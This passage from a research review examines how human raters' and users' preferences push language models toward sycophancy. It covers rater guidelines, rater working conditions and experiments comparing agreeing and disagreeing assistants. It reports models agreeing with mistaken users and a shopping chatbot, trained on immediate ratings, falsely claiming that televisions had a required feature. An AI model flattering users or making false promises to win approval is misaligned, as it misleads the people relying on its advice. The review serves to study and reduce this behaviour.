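One piece of the supporting evidence is also contradicted by its source. Quan Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues to show that Claude, trained largely from written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. But Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged, and that GPT-4 was the most robust of their five assistants when users suggested wrong answers.

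A weaker version of the argument still holds. If raters lean towards agreement under a given protocol, collecting ten times as many choices under that protocol will only measure the lean more precisely. Community Alignment is at best neutral, and does not reward correction. Asking raters to name errors may well help with factual claims, though Quan Cheng accepts that tone and helpfulness would still need preferences. But a rater who shares the mistaken belief that savings at 5% double in ten years would mark the correction as the error.

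### Choices that people don't repeat

All these measurements treat a recorded choice as the rater's real preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is generally true. They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored on a 100-point scale, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

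In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When the same person rated two requests that asked for the same thing in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical wording.

Scoring a single item is a different task from choosing between two replies, so a person whose scores vary may still choose consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. When they had first called one reply only "slightly better", they were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded those judgements when testing models and used only the "much better" ones. Ten people is a very small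 sample, but the result is to be expected, since a slight preference is easier to reverse.

Purely random choices would make a preference for agreement look smaller and could not create one. If a fifth of Chatbot Arena's untied choices were coin flips, the figure for the rest would be 61% instead of 59%. Community Alignment's raters could have been more erratic than Chatbot Arena's, but roughly three-quarters of their untied choices would have to be coin flips to bring 59% down to 52%. That seems too many for trained and well-paid annotators.

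Instability in one direction is more troublesome because it doesn't average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Nobody has reported a similar check for agreement, but Nelson and Proell observed irritation in audit leaders, which gives a reason to expect raters to judge a correction more harshly at first reading than later.

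A developer could find out by having raters judge a small sample of pairs twice, with the user mistaken in some pairs and correct in others. Discarding every slight preference, as the memory study did, would be risky here. A rater who hasn't done the sum may find a friendly reply that says ten years and a friendly reply that says 14 almost equally good, yet a model could learn to correct the figure from these comparisons. Showing raters the calculation before the second judgement would separate those who have no firm preference from those who only lacked the information to form one.

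## What raters have been instructed to reward

The developer's written instructions should help a rater decide which of two replies to the saver is better. Researchers have published the instructions from some early projects, and journalists have seen a few commercial ones, but outsiders know little about the instructions that raters at the largest companies get today.

### Published instructions, 2022 to 2025

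*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The evaluation instructions cover mistaken users. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should refute the premise, and answering that the matter isn't totally clear is a fault. A rater following these instructions would choose the reply that corrects the saver's ten-year figure. Raters can make an exception for a reply that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, but not on high-stakes subjects. OpenAI's examples of those include loan applications, so savings would probably count too.

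The training priorities are harder to apply. Suppose the saver wants a cheerful message telling their partner about the plan. One draft is charming but repeats the ten-year figure, while the other is stiff but corrects it. A rater who puts helpfulness first could choose the charming draft because it does what the user asked. The same rater could also choose the stiff draft, because the wrong figure would lead the couple to expect the money four years too early. Putting truthfulness first would favor the stiff draft, but OpenAI used that order to test the model, not to train it.

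OpenAI's researchers were exploring ways to prioritize truthfulness during training in some cases, particularly by having the model refuse certain requests. They worried that it would then refuse harmless requests too. Correcting the user carries less of that risk, since the user can still get what they asked for.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic collected its HH-RLHF dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", and part of its guidance called for an assistant that contradicts nonsense. But it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

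Under these instructions, a worker who understands compound interest should choose the correction, but one who doesn't could follow them in good faith and still choose the congratulations, because a reply that repeats a sincere mistake doesn't look like a lie. The workers also wrote the users' side of each conversation, so a correction contradicted the person judging it.

The workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. As described earlier, this risks losing comparisons that could teach a model to correct mistakes.

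In its three most confident errors on a separate test, the reward model trained on these choices preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the worst of the misleading answers themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, a model that learns this preference has little incentive to voice a doubt it can't fully support.

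A project that borrows another's rater guidelines can drop the requirement that replies be true. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) drew partly on OpenAI's guidelines but defined the more helpful reply as the one the rater personally found more useful. The faults he listed include replies that only promise to do the task or break off mid-sentence, but not false replies. He asked raters to do some light research on unfamiliar topics or skip them. Raters who share the ten-year mistake might still miss it, because they may feel familiar with the topic.

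For Community Alignment (2025), Zhang and colleagues asked annotators for their own opinions and gave them no external rubric. They told annotators to ignore what the company or other people might value, and to avoid being influenced by news articles "or other sources of information". Taken literally, this would stop an annotator who was unsure about the ten-year figure from looking it up. The instruction makes sense for a question of values, such as whether to save money or give it to a relative, but works poorly for a factual question such as how long money takes to double.

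Community Alignment nevertheless shows the smallest preference for agreement of the three datasets compared earlier, so asking raters for personal opinions doesn't inevitably lead them to reward flattery. But it is a weak test of how such raters treat plain factual mistakes. Annotators had to talk to the model about something important to them or connected with their values, and the researchers told the model that wrote other opening prompts to avoid misinformation, politics and physical health, where a mistaken user might most need correcting.

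### The rule against preaching

Commercial developers usually keep their instructions to raters confidential. Some became public because Scale AI, a data-labelling company, stored them in online documents that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays Business Insider's account of 85 such documents, which included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot.

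In July 2025, Business Insider described contractor guidelines that marked down "preachy" replies, including those that urge users to change their point of view.

Preaching is a fault. Someone who asks how to open a savings account doesn't need a paragraph on the dangers of materialism. Lecturing can also make useful disagreement less effective, because users who get a moral with every answer may stop reading before they reach an important warning.

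The rule is a problem because any correction asks the user to change their mind. Most raters probably wouldn't call it preachy to say that savings at 5% take 14 years to double. The rule is more likely to cause harm in cases like the tenant who plans to attack a negligent landlord's ratings from fake accounts. A good reply might advise against the plan and suggest reporting the mould to the housing authority. That reply urges the tenant to change their point of view, and a rater can't defend it with a calculation.

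Even occasional misuse of the rule could matter after training. Suppose raters would choose warranted corrections 55% of the time without the rule, and the rule makes them reject one in five of the corrections they would have chosen. The corrections then win 44% of comparisons. In the earlier example, the model starts by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users. Optimisation at strength 5 would reduce that figure to 14% without the rule but raise it to 59% with the rule.

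A narrower rule against preaching could define it by features that don't depend on whether the reply disagrees, such as condescension, repeated warnings, or irrelevant moral comments. A reply can agree and still be preachy, for instance by praising a user who saves money for being more responsible than most people. To test the rule, a developer could give raters the same correction with and without added moralizing. Under the new rule, the moralizing version should do worse, and the plain correction should win as often as before.

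### Hurried raters and unfamiliar subjects

Raters also need enough time and knowledge to follow their instructions. In 2025, the Guardian interviewed people who rate answers from Google's AI products, including Gemini. One felt pressured to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The contractor GlobalLogic had hired thousands of raters in the US at $16 to $21 an hour.

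Google replied that raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these judgements don't train a reward model, though they could still influence which version of a model a company releases.

Workers made similar complaints when the chatbot was called Bard. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which contract workers described assessing answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Their instructions were convoluted, and some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Some workers earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

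Three minutes is long enough to check a compound-interest calculation, if the rater thinks to, but it may not be long enough to check whether a dose is safe. A rater who can't check an answer has to rely on things like fluency and tone, so being right, which is a correction's main advantage, no longer helps it.

Not all raters work like this. One contributor to Outlier, a platform for this kind of work, told Nieman Lab that she looks up anything involving science or maths, so she would probably have caught the ten-year figure. The other contributors interviewed also described doing a lot of fact-checking.

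Raters' expertise may also be increasing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. But Hendrix (2026) observes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that even doctors and lawyers now face gig-style terms.

Some raters appear to use AI to do their work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media about the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, and adds that they "cheated with AI". If a rater gives a comparison to a chatbot, the chatbot's tendency to agree with users could enter the preference data as if it were a human choice.

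The Guardian also reported that raters were under pressure to reach a consensus, which could make them choose corrections more or less often. Suppose that 40% of raters, when working alone, do the sum and choose the correction, while the rest choose the congratulations. If they work in random pairs that must agree, at least one person has done the sum in 64% of pairs, and both have in 16%. The correction wins 64% of the time if the person who did the sum always persuades their partner, but only 16% if that person always gives in. A developer that wants consensus should have raters record their own answers before showing each other their reasons.

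### Raters who keep quiet

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, concludes that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants instead of their honest judgement, because they fear losing money. This behaviour is very close to that of Prendergast's yes men. A rater who thinks the rule against preaching is wrong, but applies it to keep the job, is doing what workplace researchers call staying silent.

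The review also finds that people checking machine-written suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones, since disagreeing takes more effort. This doesn't necessarily favour the user's view, because a correction can look plausible too. But when the user says ten years and a fluent reply repeats it, a tired rater has little reason to work out the figure.

Unclear rules can make speaking up harder. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the US, covers unclear evaluation metrics, along with problems such as time pressure and inadequate training. Employees in Detert and Edmondson's interviews felt they shouldn't raise a problem without solid data. A rater who doesn't know how the company measures good work would struggle to show that an instruction is making the work worse.

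Some developers have given raters ways to raise problems. Bai and colleagues invited selected workers to a group chat, and when the workers pointed out that a slower model made their work take longer, the researchers raised their pay. OpenAI amended its InstructGPT instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. In an anonymous survey, OpenAI's raters said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, though only 19 replied, and unhappy raters may have been less likely to do so. *Writing great instructions*, advice from Mercor, a company that supplies raters, recommends a shared spreadsheet where raters can log points that need clarifying, so that the answers don't get lost in a chat channel.

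These arrangements work best for questions about what a rule means. A rater who understands the rule but thinks it rewards flattery has to criticise the client to object, which is riskier, especially in a spreadsheet that the client's managers read. There seems to be little research on whether raters can successfully contest a guideline. A developer could start by asking raters anonymously, after each batch of work, whether any rule had made them choose a reply they thought was worse. Comparing those answers with the objections raised openly would roughly measure how much raters keep to themselves.

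### Three views of the rater's job

Whether a rater should follow a rule they disagree with depends on why the developer wants their judgement. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

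| View of the rater | What the rater tries to judge | What to do with the ten-year message |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply the designers would choose | Choose the correction if the designers want mistakes corrected, even if the other reply is more pleasant |
| Evidence about facts | Which reply is accurate | Do the sum, or leave the comparison to someone who can |
| Evidence about a community | Which reply most of its members would favour | Predict the majority's choice, even if the majority would get the sum wrong |
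| Authority | How an assistant ought to behave | Help decide whether assistants should offer corrections nobody asked for |

If raters are extending the designers' judgement, a rater who dislikes the rule against preaching should still apply it and complain separately, and the designers are free to overrule any choice. If raters are supplying evidence, designers who overrule them just because they disagree throw away information. A representative panel would have authority over questions on which reasonable people differ, but not over questions of fact, such as how long savings take to double.

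Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This would have selected raters who valued correction if the researchers did, but it would also have screened out some of the people most likely to notice any blind spot the researchers had.

He classifies HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd and didn't select workers for agreeing with its researchers. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', they matched only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a poor result if the workers were meant to copy the researchers or establish facts, but not necessarily if they were meant to represent people with different values.

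Some instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne points out that raters told to make sure replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. One rater might choose the savings correction because the company would want it, while another might choose the congratulations because most people would like them. The reward model then learns from both choices as if the raters had answered the same question.

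Coyne leaves open whether this confusion helps explain sycophancy. HH-RLHF suggests one way it might. Anthropic relied on its workers as a source of evidence but didn't expect them to check facts, so they could contribute only what they already believed about factual claims, including any misconceptions they shared with users.

His main recommendation is to split the judgement into parts and collect each in the way that suits it. For the savings message, people who can do the sum would judge the figure, and raters applying the company's style guide would judge the tone. A representative panel might decide whether an assistant should comment on a plan when nobody asked it to. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each part counts towards the reward. If tone counted for too much, a charming reply with a mistake in it could still score higher than a blunt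 correction.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now want from their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI holds that a user's instructions are usually the clearest sign of what the user values.

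Honesty and faithfulness both favour telling the saver about the 14 years, since the saver presumably wants the money to be there when they expect it. But "intent" could cause the same problem as InstructGPT's idea of helpfulness. A rater might think the saver's intent was to get a cheerful message, and so reward the cheerful draft. To avoid this, instructions based on the Model Spec would need to distinguish what users ask for from what they are trying to achieve.

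Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be tactful without sacrificing honesty, and should point out when a plan seems mistaken but leave the decision to the user. It also treats unrequested moralising as a fault. Anthropic shares the concern behind the rule against preaching, but doesn't treat every attempt to change a user's mind as preaching.

These documents describe what the companies want from their models, but the instructions human raters receive may be quite different. A developer can also have an AI model judge replies against written principles, as Anthropic does in a method called constitutional AI. The principles then serve as the rater's instructions, so an unclear word could affect every comparison the AI judges.

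Human preferences still strongly influence how a model sounds. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to measure. But a rule about style can also change what a model tells people, as the rule against preaching shows. For the tenant with the fake accounts, Anthropic's aims suggest it would be more useful for raters to ask whether the reply explained what was wrong with the plan, without a lecture, and left the choice to the tenant.

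## Experiments on how users rate an AI that disagrees

Unlike paid raters, users who rate a chatbot's replies to their own messages usually have no instructions to follow, so their ratings depend a lot on how they react when it contradicts them. Several recent experiments compare people's reactions to agreeing and disagreeing assistants. Most found that people prefer agreement, but the results seem to depend heavily on what the assistants disagreed about and what the researchers asked afterwards.

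### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used hidden instructions to create different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement and keep its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic version was instructed never to tell users they were wrong. A baseline version had no added instructions.

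The researchers tested all four versions on exam-style questions that gave no hint of the user's opinion, then on questions where a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answer. They also had 200 people in the US each discuss three policy proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one randomly assigned version and rate it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
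|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns come from different question sets, so accuracy can only be compared within a column. Under pressure, the objective version was by far the most reliable, but participants found it the least respectful and least satisfying. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

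Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, though with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The baseline was already quite agreeable: on three sets of opinion questions, it sided with the user 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. A developer who trained on ratings like these would have a reason not to make the default assistant more objective, but little reason to make it more sycophantic.

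Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy scores came from quizzes and the approval ratings from discussions with no correct answer, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Favouring a four-day week, for example, isn't a mistake, and marking down an assistant that keeps finding flaws in that opinion may be a fair response to unnecessary pushback. The objective version was also told to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

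The experiments also don't clearly show that people lost anything by preferring the other versions. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one version of the assistant and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with nine for those with the baseline, but an AI grader's scores showed no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every version. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline, but the evidence for an overall effect on confidence loss weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

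An older experiment, reported in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), measured both approval and accuracy in the same task. People solving crosswords with AI help found one model, TextDavinci, significantly more helpful than the others. But it improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. The researchers suspected that it gave wrong answers fluently and confidently. Users can therefore overrate an assistant even when they have no opinion for it to agree with.

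### Choosing an adviser for a personal problem

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants before choosing between them. One assistant affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. All three had the same instructions on tone and conversational style, so this study isolates the effect of agreement better than the four-version study.

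When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The other two got 25% and 20%, calculated from the published statistics.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging assistant, they were also more likely to say their choice was the easiest to talk to, but less likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

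Another experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored about half a standard deviation higher on understanding and care, and almost three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on recognising the user's strengths. The two assistants scored nearly the same on practical advice and new perspectives.

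A developer who asks users which assistant they want to keep talking to may therefore learn mostly which one made them feel understood. Training on their answers could make a model much more likely to agree with mistaken users. If the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, users would choose the sycophantic assistant over the challenging one in at least 69% of direct comparisons. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with 30% of mistaken users, optimising for these choices at strength 5 would raise that rate to about 96%, compared with 68% for HH-RLHF.

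That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the three assistants differed much more than two drafts from one model usually do. The challenging assistant also had instructions to point out flaws and contradictions whether or not the user had made a mistake. This made it more like a devil's advocate than a source of warranted disagreement, so users with a sensible plan had good reason to prefer another assistant.

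Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing warranted disagreement in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, who had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with an assistant discussed possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one did, and more strongly intended to follow its advice. They also felt increasingly understood as the weeks went on.

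They did report less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, but ratings of individual conversations would not have shown it.

### When the user is probably in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Science that shares several authors with ELEPHANT, gives better experimental evidence that people reward inappropriate agreement. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the poster in disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, forum voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from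 their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming assistant compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
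| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred affirming replies, even though these made them less willing to put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Affirming replies also raised trust in the assistant by 6 to 9% and willingness to use it again by 13%, both in imagined disputes, where the style of the replies varied, and in people's own conflicts.

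Asking users to reward objectivity might not fix this, because participants, who each saw only one assistant, often described the affirming ones as objective, fair or honest. In the three-way choice described earlier, some people singled out the challenging assistant as the most objective, so flattery may be easier to recognise when users can compare assistants.

The results for people's own conflicts need more caution. Nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right to resent the disapproval. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. The ratings could therefore mean that participants liked affirmation, disliked disapproval, or both.

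One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The warmer style had no significant effect on quality ratings or on whether participants thought they were in the right.

### Disagreement that people liked

People don't always choose the adviser that endorses their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons the person would share. A second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money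 would help them care for their children.

Participants picked this last adviser 40% of the time, more often than the one that matched both their reasons and their decision (about 31%). This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as drafting messages or acting on their behalf.

The dilemmas were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may not have felt contradicted. Still, the result suggests that users may accept a correction more readily when it starts from something they want. A reply to the saver could begin with the goal of having the money in ten years, then explain that the plan will miss that date by about four years.

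Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that wording can help too. They showed 200 people posts from the same kind of Reddit dispute, each with two replies telling the poster they were in the wrong. One reply was the original, and the other was a rewrite that engaged more thoughtfully with the poster's point of view. Rewrites of comments by people scored 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale, while rewrites of replies by AI models scored only 0.13 points higher.

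The AI replies had also become much more receptive by the researchers' measure, so raters had probably found the originals polite enough. This limits how much a developer can expect to gain by softening the tone of an already polite assistant. The raters were also not involved in the dispute, and a poster might react differently to the same verdict.

When Isley and colleagues made human comments more receptive, the comments scored as more sycophantic on measures drawn mainly from ELEPHANT, even though 98% kept their original verdict. The earlier evidence on social sycophancy, a slight preference for validating and indirect replies in existing datasets, could therefore partly reflect a preference for considerate disagreement. A protocol that penalised every validating phrase would also penalise some corrections that it should reward.

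Simply telling a model to be more receptive can also make it defer more. The researchers avoided this by anchoring the model to its independent judgement before asking for a receptive reply.

### The user or an outsider?

The user who receives a correction has the most to gain from it and often knows the most about the situation, but they may also want to protect a plan or their self-image. An outside rater has less to defend but has to rely on what the user wrote.

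No published experiment seems to have had users and uninvolved people rate the same replies disagreeing with the user. The closest evidence is a comparison between the Science paper's two designs. The estimated effect of affirmation on quality ratings was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, but it should have been largest there if personal stakes were the main reason for rewarding agreement. However, the other participants were not really outsiders, because they imagined themselves as the poster, and they read a single reply instead of holding a conversation.

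Studies of other kinds of reply show that users and outside raters judge differently. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outsiders' ratings of empathetic chatbots were a poor guide to users' experience, and recommended relying on users' own ratings. That makes sense for learning whether a conversation felt supportive, but less sense for learning whether the user needed correcting, because a flattering conversation can feel very supportive.

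But outsiders don't reliably spot flattery. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), 94 US adults read AI replies to other people's posts about their troubles. The replies came from a model told to act as either a close friend or a therapist. Across a much larger set of posts, the friend replies more often endorsed the poster's account of events, while the therapist replies more often offered another way of seeing them. The outsiders rated the two about equally helpful, giving the friend replies 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist replies 2.78.

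The outsiders also missed much of the endorsement when asked to look for it. Two clinically trained raters agreed on 30 instances, and the outsiders' majority vote caught 18 of them. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with agreement of only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since the poster may have been treated badly. But outsiders who don't notice that one reply endorses more than another can't consider that when choosing between them.

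Third-party raters can misread the user as well as the reply. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), human annotators and AI models tried to identify the emotions that writers had reported for their own posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from chance level to 0.45. A rater who mistakes a joke for distress, or nervousness for confidence, could easily misjudge how firm a reply should be.

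A correction that seems right can be wrong if the user left out a fact. Suppose the saver forgot to mention a plan to add $30 at the end of each year for every $1,000 in the account. With those deposits, the money will double in ten years after all. An outsider would still reward the reply that says 14 years, but the saver would know that it didn't account for the deposits. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) addresses this problem for health and financial advice by having evaluators judge the safety of the same replies with and without a description of the user's circumstances.

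A developer could use the user's knowledge without giving the user the final verdict. The user would say what the reply got wrong about their situation, and an outsider would then judge the reply using those facts. "I'm also paying in $30 a year" should change the outsider's judgement, but "I don't like being told I'm wrong" should not. Ma and colleagues used the same distinction between evidence and bare pressure to test models. Asking users first would also let them point out false corrections, which an outsider might otherwise reward for sounding careful.

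The user's rating should probably stand on questions about their own experience, such as whether a reply was clear or needlessly harsh. Users are also best placed to judge which of two sound options suits their values, but not to settle questions of fact.

The comparison of users and paid annotators suggested earlier could show how much ratings change because users defend their own plans and annotators lack context. It would need users' real plans, some with a known mistake and some without, and a second group of annotators who were also told about each user's circumstances. If users favoured agreement with mistaken plans more than these informed annotators did, that would suggest users were defending their plans. If the uninformed annotators rewarded more false corrections than the informed ones, that would suggest the missing context matters too.

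Paid annotators can't always be given the context, because users may not want strangers to read about their debts or their marriage. An AI judge is one alternative. In the study of emotional support, two AI judges matched the trained raters' average on endorsement fairly well (0.63 and 0.65), though Chi and colleagues warn that such judges may share blind spots with the models they assess. A developer could check for this by giving the same cases to the AI judge and to human raters who see the context with the users' consent, including some cases in which the user was right.

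## Experiments that change instructions and interfaces

HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference affected their raters. An experiment can change only one part of a protocol, such as the question shown to raters. Researchers have run several such experiments, but most used AI judges, computer games or quiz questions rather than asking people to choose between two replies to a mistaken user.

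### Changing the question, the training or the display

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can change the standard people use to compare two things without changing what they want. Participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

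After learning these rules, everyone could judge a path by the points it earned or by how close each move came to the best one available. These standards can lead to different judgments. In the researchers' example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

The researchers tried three changes. In one, they displayed each path's score on one of the standards without telling people to use it. In another, they trained people to calculate the score themselves. In the third, they only reworded the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

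| Change | People in each group | Towards the points standard | Towards the decision standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small shift | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Training in the decision standard may have failed to carry over because it was tiring: people who learned it reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also already leaned towards that standard, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random jumps, the reworded question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage a third standard, based on expected results, but it significantly moved people towards the decision standard.

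A computer trained on the altered choices usually steered the vehicle better than one trained on ordinary choices, but training people in the points standard made the results worse in the original game. The significance tests compared individual choices rather than people, so the evidence from groups of nine or ten people is weaker than the test results suggest.

These tasks were also very different from a conversation about savings. The participants knew how the game awarded points, so the researchers only had to change how participants used that knowledge. Rewording the question won't help a rater who wrongly believes that savings at 5% double in ten years. Showing a worked calculation beside the two replies would be the closest equivalent to displaying the score, and the results suggest that it would help more than rewording the question.

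Still, rewording the question takes little effort, and even a small effect could be worth having. Suppose a new wording lowered the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply from 55% to 52%. In the earlier example of a model that starts by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users, optimisation at strength 5 would then raise that rate to 39% instead of 54%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own views to teach it a norm. Telling raters that the model will treat thousands of other savers the same way might make them less lenient towards this one. It could also make them more cautious about contradicting anyone, so the test should include savers whose figure is correct.

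### Letting raters see the consequences

Real advice has no score to show the judge, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested showing a simulation of what happens after the user acts on the advice.

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for raising the shopper's hopes. In Liang and colleagues' method, a model simulates the outcome without seeing what the chatbot promised, so a false promise can still persuade the shopper to buy but can't make the product better in the simulation.

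The simulation has to run far enough ahead. The researchers prove that stopping it after N steps distorts the comparison between two replies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, this limit falls from 9 with no simulation to about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.13 after forty. The proof covers only what happens after the simulation stops, and assumes that everything before that point is accurate.

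Liang and colleagues trained small Llama chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger model played the shopper, rated the conversations and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored the shopper's benefit as −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. After training on immediate ratings, one chatbot earned almost perfect ratings but an average benefit of −0.71. It falsely told a shopper that two televisions had the required resolution. When the same model was trained instead on ratings given after the simulated outcomes, its ratings were lower, but the average benefit was +0.18.

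The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
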